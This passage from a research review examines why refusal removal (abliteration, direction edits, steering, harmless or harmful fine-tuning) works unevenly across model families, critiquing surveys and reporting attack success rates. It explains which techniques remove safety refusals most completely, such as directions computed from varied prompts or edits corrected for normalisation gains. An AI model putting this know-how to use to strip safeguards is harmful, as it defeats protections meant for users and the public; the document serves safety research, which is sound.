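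After the search-based edit, the eight models refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. Zephyr 7B refused the fewest, but its developers had trained it without a focus on safety, so it may have refused few requests before the edit. Mistral 7B refused 16, Llama 3.1 8B refused 24, Qwen3 8B and Yi each refused 25, Qwen2.5 7B refused 42 and StableLM 2 12B refused 54. The edit also tended to disturb ordinary output most in the models that kept the most refusals.

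The scoring probably overstates how many refusals remained. The list of refusal phrases included words such as "illegal", which often appear in answers that comply. On a separate set of 900 responses, phrase matching classed 72% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 96% that way. The figure for Qwen2.5 7B also looks high compared with Young's later study, in which three direction-based edits left the same model refusing between 12% and 21% of requests.

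The 24-model survey reported almost no loss of ability. Scores on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. But MMLU can miss damage like that seen in Yi, whose MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points while its mathematics score collapsed. Programming scores can also fall. In Young's 2026 study, the higher-rank edit lowered OLMo 2 32B's score on one programming test by 13.2 points, and the several-directions edit lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on the same test by 8.4 points.

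Some side effects appear in more than one family. Fafuła found that the edited Gemma and Qwen models both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they explained their bets on shares, although their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Fafuła attributes this difference to the underlying models, because the same publisher edited both with the same method.

### Small models and identical training

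*refusal direction abliteration in falcon3 1b instruct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a very small model, with about a billion parameters, that refused 98 of 100 harmful requests before its refusal direction was removed and complied with 94 of 100 afterward. The edited model still answered 99 of 100 harmless requests. This adds Falcon3 to the families in which the method works, but the evidence is one edit of one model.

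Results at this size vary as much as they do in larger models. The survey found one of its largest drops in Gemma 3 1B, while FAR.AI's search found no usable direction in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Small models may also refuse too little to begin with to be good tests, as Hadetskyi and colleagues noted of Qwen3-0.6B. Success in a model of this size is therefore weak evidence of how a model fifty times larger from the same developer will respond.

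*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied twelve models trained with the same recipe from different random starting points. Removing each model's own refusal direction doubled its compliance with plainly harmful requests in all twelve. Doubling can mean a small change if a model rarely complied to begin with, and the study covers only one recipe. Still, the effect appeared in every model, whereas the drop in the survey ranged from nothing to almost half of all requests. Chance differences between training runs are therefore unlikely to be the main reason released models respond so differently.

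## Do differences in training explain which models lose refusal easily?

Training has a large effect on how easily a model loses refusal. Versions of one base model that differ only in safety training can end up tens of percentage points apart after the same later fine-tuning. It is much less clear that training explains the differences between released families, because developers disclose too little to check and the broadest attempt to predict responsiveness from the training method has serious problems.

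### What developers disclose

Meta describes its safety training for Llama in more detail than the developers of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral describe theirs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports supervised fine-tuning for safety, followed by DPO. Both stages mix adversarial prompts, which the model should refuse, with borderline prompts, which look similar but should get a helpful answer. Meta tuned the ratio between the two and examined how the best ratio changes with model size. It also filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, according to Taraghi and colleagues.

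Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), on data that it selected partly for safety. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the group's average. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions GRPO only in a stage that teaches reasoning with 3,995 problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A later stage of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 tasks, but its stated aims are abilities such as following instructions and using tools. The report describes no safety stage in post-training, although the finished models refuse harmful requests.

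Only the largest Qwen3 models went through these stages. The models with up to 14 billion parameters, and one with 30 billion, learned by distillation, or imitating a larger "teacher" model. They first trained on the teacher's answers, then generated their own and adjusted their token probabilities to match the teacher's. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, also note that Qwen3-8B skipped every reinforcement-learning stage.

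The safety training Google describes varies across Gemma generations. Its report on the first Gemma describes no dedicated safety fine-tuning, though safety influenced the choice of training data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large teacher, then reinforcement learning with the BOND, WARM and WARP techniques, using rewards meant partly to reduce harmfulness. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) refers in general terms to data filtering and "train-time mitigations".

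Mistral discloses the least about its safety training. Taraghi and colleagues found no mention of safety fine-tuning in the technical report on Mistral 7B, and the model's documentation states that it has no moderation mechanism. Yet the model gave safe responses to 55% of harmful requests in their tests, so a model can refuse often without any declared safety training.

These descriptions are too coarse to explain differences even within one family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. The search succeeded 14.7 percentage points more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2, then 21.3 points less often against Gemma 4, and both changes appeared in every repeat. The paper suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training. But it can't rule out a change in the training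 data, a change in the post-training recipe, or greater capability making the model easier for the search to exploit, because separating these explanations would require training details the researchers don't have. The same missing details limit comparisons of how Gemma models respond to refusal removal.

### Does the training method predict responsiveness?

Hadetskyi and colleagues nevertheless looked for a pattern in their 24-model survey of abliteration. They concluded that the safety-training method predicts the loss of refusal better than size, family or architecture does. They gave each model a training label and reported these results:

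| Training label | Models | Developers | Fall in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, alone or with another method | 3 | Microsoft, Allen Institute for AI | 22–47, median about 30 |
| PPO and DPO | 6 | Meta | around 20–25 |
| Other reinforcement learning | 4 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | around 20–25 for "RLHF-based" models |
| GRPO | 6 | Alibaba | 5–8 |
| BOND, WARM and WARP | 3 | Google | about 13–48 |
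| Undisclosed | 2 | Mistral | less than 1 |

(PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The survey's training labels hardly separate the effect of training from the effect of developer. Every GRPO model in the survey comes from Alibaba, so a low score for GRPO could equally reflect Alibaba's data, its architecture or anything else its models share. For the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, which make up 17 of the 24, grouping by training label gives the same groups as grouping by family. The survey still ranks family as the weaker predictor, but that ranking can only come from the other seven models or from how the researchers summarised the groups.

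The figure for GRPO, 5 to 8 points, also conflicts with the survey's measurements. All six Qwen3 models have the GRPO label, but their refusal fell by 1 to 39 points. That figure might still describe the middle of the group. Qwen3-8B lost more refusal than the typical DPO-trained model.

The label is also wrong for most of these models. Four of the six, including the 8B and 14B versions, were distilled from teachers trained with GRPO rather than trained with it directly. The published training method also doesn't explain the widest gap in the family, since Qwen3-8B lost far more refusal than Qwen3-14B although Alibaba describes the same pipeline for both. The two models may have had different teachers, since Alibaba used two, or the survey's fixed procedure may have worked better on one than the other.

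The evidence that DPO makes models susceptible to refusal removal comes from three models, two of them from Microsoft. Meta also used DPO, but Hadetskyi and colleagues put its six Llama models in a separate group in their survey because they list those models as trained with PPO too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes safety training with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Adding the Llama models to the DPO group would make that group's results mixed, because the survey rates Llama 4 Scout resistant and two other Llama models only partly susceptible.

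The Mistral result is also weak evidence that undisclosed training protects refusal, because Young removed most refusals from Mistral models with tuned edits. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction whose removal reduced refusals in all 13 of their models, whether developers had aligned them by fine-tuning or preference optimisation.

Two models that share training data can behave alike even if they come from different families. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen base model on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues took five opening sentences from the Llama version's reasoning about one harmful request and had both versions continue from each sentence 15 times. They scored compliance from 0 to 1. Both versions complied almost fully after two of the openings (0.87 or higher) and hardly at all after two others (0.15 or lower). Their scores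 differed clearly only after the fifth (0.18 and 0.58).

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both versions inherited these associations from R1. They had no comparison model with a different teacher, so any reasoning model might react to these sentences in the same way. When the team removed refusal directions from both versions, and from Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, harmful compliance rose in all four models. The method was less reliable than in models that answer without reasoning first, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% relative to the original scores. It worked both on gpt-oss, which had explicit safety training, and on the DeepSeek models, which apparently lacked it.

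### Safety built into pretraining

A better test holds the base model fixed and varies its training. Agnihotri and colleagues did this with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, using six versions that another team had pretrained on different data:

- an ordinary mixture of text
- only text that classifiers rated safe
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
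- the same, with tags marking harmful content
- safe and rewritten text plus examples of refusals
- all of these measures together

All the versions had the same size and architecture. Agnihotri and colleagues used the same procedure to remove a direction from each one, and tested each on 50 harmful requests before and after the removal.

A high refusal rate before the edit did not reliably predict how much refusal would survive it. The version trained on safe and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterward. The versions trained on ordinary text or on safe text alone also lost refusals. Adding either tags or refusal examples reduced the loss, and the version that combined all the measures lost the least.

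None of the six versions was trained on refusals alone, although the paper's summary calls "refusal-only" training the most fragile kind and Hadetskyi and colleagues repeat the claim. The one version trained on refusal examples was also trained on safe and rewritten text, and it was among the more robust.

The experiment can probably distinguish the best version from the worst, but not neighbouring ones. With only 50 requests per version, the margins of error are wide, and Agnihotri and colleagues report no error bars. They also find the refusal direction in an unusual way, and a version may seem robust if the procedure misses its direction. The released files' names suggest that the version with every measure had a different instruction-tuning mix from the rest, so pretraining may not have been the only difference.

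Nobody repeated this comparison in a second family. Agnihotri and colleagues edited only the released versions of models from other families, so they did not test the effect of varying those models' pretraining.

A follow-up, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), used distillation to pass this kind of safety from a safety-pretrained teacher with 1.7 billion parameters to an ordinary student model, the standard SmolLM2-1.7B. When the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for it, it became almost as robust as the teacher. When it learned from text it hadn't written, it could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety post-training. The Qwen3 pipeline uses both kinds of distillation, so we can't tell how much of its teacher's robustness a model inherited just from knowing that it was distilled.

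### Does more safety training help?

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of safety training. They trained four versions of the Llama 2 7B base model with DPO, on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 examples from a public dataset of human preferences. After this training, each version answered at most one of 100 harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, and repeated the test with a language model as judge.

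In the paper's main text, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was 33% for the version with the least safety data and 15% for the version with the most. In the detailed results, the rate was 53% with the least safety data, then 32%, 36% and 15% as the amount rose. A third comparison, which covers only the smallest and largest amounts, gives 47% and 11%. All three sets of figures show a benefit from the larger dataset, somewhere between 18 and 38 percentage points.

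The four versions were almost indistinguishable before the later fine-tuning, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the difference. One would expect this if extra safety training keeps raising the probability of refusal after the model already refuses everything. The versions also differed in how long they trained, because each went through its dataset three times and the datasets differed in size. Based on the batch size in the paper, this comes to about 530 updates for the smallest dataset and 1,540 for the largest. Longer training on the same examples might have helped as much as adding new ones.

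Perin and colleagues propose an explanation based on the weights. Let *D* be the change that safety training makes to a weight matrix, and *F* the change that later fine-tuning adds. They take the *k* directions that account for most of *D*, and call the space these span the safety subspace. If *P* projects a matrix onto that subspace, the shares of the total change that lie in it before and after fine-tuning are

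*R*_before = ‖*PD*‖ / ‖*D*‖ and *R*_after = ‖*P*(*D* + *F*)‖ / ‖*D* + *F*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With *k* = 10, the average share fell from 0.43 to 0.17 in the version with the least safety data, which kept 39% of it. In the version with the most, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22, so that version kept 56%. The versions that kept more of the share tended to stay safer.

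This pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning damages a small, safety-relevant part of the weights, but it doesn't prove it. *R*_after would fall even if *F* lay entirely outside the subspace, because the total change would grow while the safety part stayed intact. The pattern also comes from only four versions of one model.

Perin and colleagues extended the comparison to other fine-tuning data and to Mistral 7B, which went through its safety data once instead of three times. The attack success rates after fine-tuning were:

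| Model and later fine-tuning | 22,500 safety examples | 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 69% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, ten-example attack | 69% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B, general instructions | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B, ten-example attack | 48% | 37% |

More safety data helped in four of the six comparisons. In Mistral, it didn't help for mathematics, the task that gave the clearest result in Llama. The figures for the ten-example attack are averages of three runs, which varied widely. In Mistral with the larger safety dataset, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests in one run, none in another and 42% in the third. An 11-point difference between such averages therefore means very little.

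The large effect in Llama 2 didn't clearly carry over to a second family. But it does show that two models with the same architecture and training method, and nearly identical refusal rates, can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, which a label such as "DPO" would not reveal.

### Three objectives on three base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied the training objective instead. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways each. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added, before each answer, written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a preference method that rewards the model for imitating the better of two answers and for preferring it to the other.

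All the methods used the same training settings, but ORPO used different data. Both supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team built a separate dataset of 11,179 prompts for it. Differences between the two supervised methods are therefore easier to attribute to the objective than differences involving ORPO.

The team computed a refusal direction for each of the nine trained models and compared directions within each family by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In all three families, training moved the direction away from the base model's, and each objective produced a different direction. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the fine-tuning and ORPO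 directions still had a similarity of 0.72 late in the network. Because the pattern appeared in three families, it is the best-replicated finding among these experiments.

But Nguyen and colleagues didn't remove the directions, so they did not test which objective makes refusal easiest to remove. Most of their steering experiments added refusal. At the most effective locations, this lowered the success rate of disguised harmful requests by 18.8 points in the Gemma model trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama, steering destroyed general ability under every objective. For example, the ordinarily fine-tuned version's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero.

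The experiment closest to refusal removal steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal. Its refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly. Its refusal of harmful requests may have been harder to remove, or the steering may just have been too weak.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also finds that training affects how a model responds to an added refusal direction. When the researchers added the Llama 3.1 8B base model's refusal direction to a supervised fine-tuned version, that version refused 85% of inputs. The same direction had less effect on Meta's Instruct version. The paper suggests that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's internal tendency to refuse, but the two versions probably also differ in their training data.

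None of these experiments compares DPO with GRPO, so the survey's main claim remains untested under controlled conditions. Nguyen and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning methods like GRPO because a model that learns from its own answers changes its training data as it trains, so the models would no longer have been matched on data.

Their results also show how much the base model matters when the training is the same. They tested each model on 420 harmful requests, most of them disguised in some way. The attack success rates were:

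| Base model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Gemma had the least safe base model of the three, so Google's post-training probably explains the very low rate of unsafe answers that made Google's own Gemma 2 9B look so resistant to LoRA.

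After ordinary fine-tuning on identical data, Qwen was more than 20 points safer than the other two models, but most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of a successful attack by 1.3 in Llama and 1.8 in both Gemma and Qwen, so it moved the three models by broadly similar amounts from very different starting points.

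## Do architecture and the internal form of refusal explain the rest?

Differences in training do not explain some results, such as why edits to a single direction remove so much less refusal from Olmo 3.1 than from OLMo 2. Researchers have suggested that refusal may depend on the first few tokens of a response, that some models may represent it in several directions, that some architectures may weaken an edit's effect, and that later layers may compensate for the edit. Of these explanations, researchers have directly tested only the architectural one in large models from two families, and it accounts for little of the difference between Olmo 3.1 and OLMo 2.

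### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, because once a model has written "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is already likely. If the opening changes, little stops the model from giving a harmful answer. A small amount of fine-tuning could therefore remove refusal by changing only the probabilities of those first few tokens.

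*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until no harmful request in their test succeeded. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the attack success rate to 85.7% for the model trained on 256 examples and 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000. When they made every response start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%, with no change to the weights. However, a model trained on ordinary text will tend to continue an apology as an apology, so this doesn't prove that the safety training survived beyond the opening.

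If the idea is right, models with ordinary safety training should be fragile in general, which matches how few examples remove refusal in several families. It can predict which family will lose refusal first only if families differ in how far into a response their safety training reaches. The two Llama versions suggest such differences are possible. The refusal phrase prevented 59% of otherwise successful attacks in the version with less safety training and 96% in the version with more. Testing whether this explains differences between families would require running the same experiment on each of them.

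### Repetitive openings

How varied a model's refusals are may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2 1B. To choose the next token, a model compares its final activation with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a refusal in the training data begins with token *r*, whose output vector is *w*ᵣ, and the model currently gives each token *k* probability *pₖ*. Training on that first token favours moving the final activation in the direction

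*w*ᵣ − Σ *pₖwₖ*,

towards the vector for *r* and away from the average of what the model predicts now. If every refusal begins with "I", the same vector *w*ᵣ appears in the push for every harmful request. The changes from training then concentrate in few directions, and removing one direction undoes more of them.

Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if all the vectors in a set lie along one line, and *n* if they spread equally over *n* perpendicular directions. For opening tokens, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all 80 refusals begin with the same token and 4 if four opening tokens are equally common.

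To test how the variety of refusal openings affects removal, Labunets trained versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings had activations of higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusal less. However, the versions needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and the effect of removal changed considerably during training.

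Stable rank can't be the whole explanation even in OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI released versions of this model from several stages of post-training. Removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect on the supervised fine-tuning version than on the DPO and later versions, although their stable ranks were similar.

Young suggests that more varied openings might explain why Olmo 3.1 resists direction-based edits, but did not measure the model's stable rank. If so, varied openings may protect against little more than the simplest edits, since the higher-rank edit removed most of Olmo 3.1's refusals. Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction.

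### One direction or several?

If several directions contribute to refusal in some models, an edit that removes only one should leave more refusal behind in those models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for multiple directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of averaging activations, they searched directly for directions that control refusal, and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone with *n* dimensions contains every vector

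λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which the *b*s are perpendicular to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

All three families had cones of up to five dimensions, so the number of dimensions doesn't obviously distinguish the families. Within Qwen2.5, larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues think this may be because larger models have wider residual streams, which hold 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

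Removing any one direction in the cone reduces refusal, so a cone with more dimensions gives an attacker more directions that work and does not necessarily make refusal harder to remove. As the cones grew, more of the sampled directions also had little effect.

The same study has better evidence that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because removing one early in the network can change how strongly later activations point along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other this way at any layer. They found several, though each further one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, and removing four was more effective than removing the ordinary difference-of-means direction. However, a search like this finds directions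 that can control refusal, whether or not the model normally uses them. Ordinary input can at least affect one of these directions. The researchers found text that suppressed it when added to a harmful request, and this got past the model's refusals 36% of the time.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hateful requests, requests missing necessary information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Some directions produced moral objections, for example,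 and others short expressions of confusion.

Adding a direction until a model refuses nearly everything is a poor way to detect differences, because all the directions end up near 100%. Removing them gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of originally refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing after the removal of one direction:

| Model | Directions from one kind of refusal, lowest to highest | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
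|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |

Gemma looks highly resistant if researchers compute the direction from one kind of refusal, but not if they use the mixture. In all three models, a single direction removed most refusals if it came from sufficiently varied prompts. Some apparent resistance may therefore come from a poor estimate of the direction, which is also a likely reason two studies disagreed about Mistral. However, the paper reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% that the same direction achieved in Gemma in this test.

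The cones and the nearly interchangeable directions may reflect the same structure. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal and others in only one or two. Directions rebuilt from these features closely matched the originals, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Different refusal directions could therefore be mixtures of partly shared features.

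*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions must be removed to suppress refusal of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, removing one was enough, and removing up to five brought little further benefit. In Qwen, removing three or more began to make the answers incoherent. Several ways of computing the direction worked about equally well.

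Wang and colleagues found that removing as many as five directions did not reliably suppress refusal when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. A model can therefore refuse in ways that the usual refusal direction doesn't control. But this probably doesn't explain why Llama 2 kept refusing under its default safety prompt after Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction. Llama 2's prompt more closely resembles an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, and removing one direction overcame that instruction in both of Wang and colleagues' models.

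A comparison of smaller models suggests that a single direction is not always enough. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an undated online write-up, reports the highest compliance its author achieved by removing one direction from each of seven models:

| Model | Highest compliance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |
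| Phi-3 mini | about 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |

*Refusal Structure Across Models* interprets the low figures as a sign that refusal in the two Llama 3.2 models spreads over several directions, with Phi-3 mini in between. Directions computed at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar across the later layers, while those in Llama 3.2 1B were not. Since the three Llama models come from one developer, this difference in structure can't be a fixed property of the family. The search may also have missed a better direction, because Cheng and colleagues found one that worked in Llama 3.2 3B.

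### Layers that rescale their output

A model's architecture can weaken an edit even if refusal depends on only one direction. A weight edit fully stops a component from writing along the refusal direction *r* only if the component's output goes straight into the residual stream. The Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 models normalise the output first. They rescale it to a standard size, then multiply each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. The gains can reintroduce the direction that the edit removed.

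In the toy model from earlier, *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and the edited component writes (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the output has no component along *r*. If the gains are 2 and 1, the output becomes (1.6, −0.6), and its dot product with *r* is 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48. The example omits the rescaling, which changes the output's length but not its direction. Projecting *r* out of the residual stream avoids this problem because it happens after the gains are applied.

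Uncorrected weight edits should therefore work less well on Gemma and OLMo models than on otherwise similar Qwen and Mistral models. But normalisation alone doesn't make a model resistant, since the refined direction edit removed nearly all of OLMo 2 32B's refusals without any correction. To measure the effect, Young adjusted this edit for the gains and repeated the search on all four models that normalise their outputs:

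| Model | Refusal after the refined edit | After the corrected edit | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2% | 41.0% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4% | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6% | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0% | 57.5% | 7.5 |

The correction lowered refusal in every model, with larger drops in the newer model of each pair. However, even the 19.9-point drop in Gemma 4 is within the 26-point margin for chance variation between runs. The corrected edit also badly damaged Gemma 4's other abilities, so part of the drop may not reflect a cleaner removal of refusal.

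The OLMo result is clearer because the correction narrowed the gap between the older and newer models only from 61 points to 57, so this part of the architecture explains very little of the gap. Young corrected only the refined edit, so the gains may still have weakened the other direction-based edits.

Another possible architectural cause is a few unusually large values in the residual stream. These can dominate the difference between two averages, so the computed direction reflects them more than refusal. Some developers of editing tools blame such outliers for failures on Gemma 3. Young found unusually large gains in both Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but the plain direction edit failed completely only on Gemma 4. Large gains alone therefore can't explain the failure, and Young did not test for other causes.

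### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. An edit might work less well in such a model if different experts contribute to refusal in different ways, or if the edit changes which experts the router chooses. Young's study included only models without experts, so it doesn't test either possibility.

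*Refusal Steering* (2025) examined one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The entries of its steering vector, sorted by size, declined gradually instead of dropping sharply after the first few. The paper takes this as evidence that refusal is distributed across many dimensions and not concentrated in a single direction. But a single direction can have many large entries, just as the direction (0.6, 0.8) has two. The paper also reports a correlation of up to 0.835 between refusal and activations projected onto a steering vector, which suggests that one direction captures much of the behaviour.

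Results from other mixture-of-experts models don't show a consistent pattern either. In the survey by Hadetskyi and colleagues, Kimi K2 lost some of its refusal. Llama 4 Scout resisted removal, but so did Mistral Large, which has no experts. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having experts.

### Compensation in later layers

When researchers disable one component of a language model, later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Young notes that a model with stronger self-repair would retain more refusal after the same edit, even if it represents refusal the same way other models do. A deeper network might also have more layers left to compensate. Young did not measure self-repair in any of the ten models, so its role in their differences is conjecture.

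Some evidence suggests that refusal can have backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones. If an edit removes a direction completely at every layer, later layers can't rebuild refusal along that direction and would have to use another. Such self-repair would look much like refusal that depends on several directions. After a partial edit, or one that affects only some layers, the original direction could more easily return.

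The experiments with perpendicular directions show a different interaction. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, later activations pointed less strongly along the other, so the rest of the network didn't compensate through that second direction. But they had selected these directions because removing them reduces refusal, so they were unlikely to find much compensation.

Researchers could test whether self-repair explains the differences between families by making the same partial edit in several models and measuring how much of the refusal signal returns at each later layer. If self-repair is the explanation, more of the signal should return in models that still refuse more often after the edit.

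### Does fine-tuning break the route to refusal?

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly connects a model's recognition of harmful requests to refusal, rather than teaching the recognition itself. Harmless fine-tuning would then disturb this connection, which they call routing, without erasing the recognition, and this would explain why refusals return so easily. In their experiments, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

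To locate the damage, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. Let *g* be the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and *v* a direction of change with length 1. Sharpness is the average of (*g*·*v*)² over many requests, maximized over *v*. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's final feed-forward matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

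The rise in sharpness could result from the loss of refusal rather than cause it. The gradient is close to zero when a model gives a refusal a probability near 1, and it tends to grow as refusal becomes less likely. This growth would raise sharpness even if fine-tuning had done nothing special to the last layer, but it wouldn't easily explain why the middle layers became less sharp.

The team also read out which tokens each layer favoured. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance.

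This last result is weak evidence of where the damage lies. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and compares it with the output vectors, so copying that layer's activation from the safe model almost guarantees the same first token. The effect of copying earlier layers, which grew with depth, is more informative. Lee and colleagues' similar experiments on six models provide broader support for the same general account, but they don't show that families differ in how fragile the route is.

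Guo and colleagues' internal measurements appear to come only from Llama 3.1 8B, but they also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. Averaged over two runs, the attack success rates were:

| Harmless fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples from Alpaca | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples from Dolly | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples from Alpaca | 2.4% | 4.5% |
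| LoRA, 5,000 examples from Alpaca | 44.8% | 9.1% |

(Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions with answers.)

Training all the weights on 100 examples removed more refusal from Llama with one dataset and from Qwen with the other, so neither model was consistently more fragile. It also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0% and Qwen's from 74.3% to 69.7%.

A large difference appeared only after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. After this training, Llama was also less safe than Qwen in both versions that had been given extra safety training, at 58.8% against 21.2% and 31.2% against 16.7%. Guo and colleagues attribute the general rise to many small changes that gradually build up and eventually overwhelm the route to refusal. They would need the same internal measurements for Qwen to explain why this happened so much faster in Llama.

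## Can training make refusal survive both methods?

Some training methods make refusal survive removal of the refusal direction, and others help it survive harmful fine-tuning. But when researchers tested both kinds of removal on the same model, protection against direction removal did nothing to stop fine-tuning. Combining defences helped, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of harmful requests and direction removal on 67%.

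Testing these defences can also help show why refusals are easy to remove. If changing one part of a model's training makes its refusals harder to remove, that part was probably one of the reasons.

### Training with the direction removed

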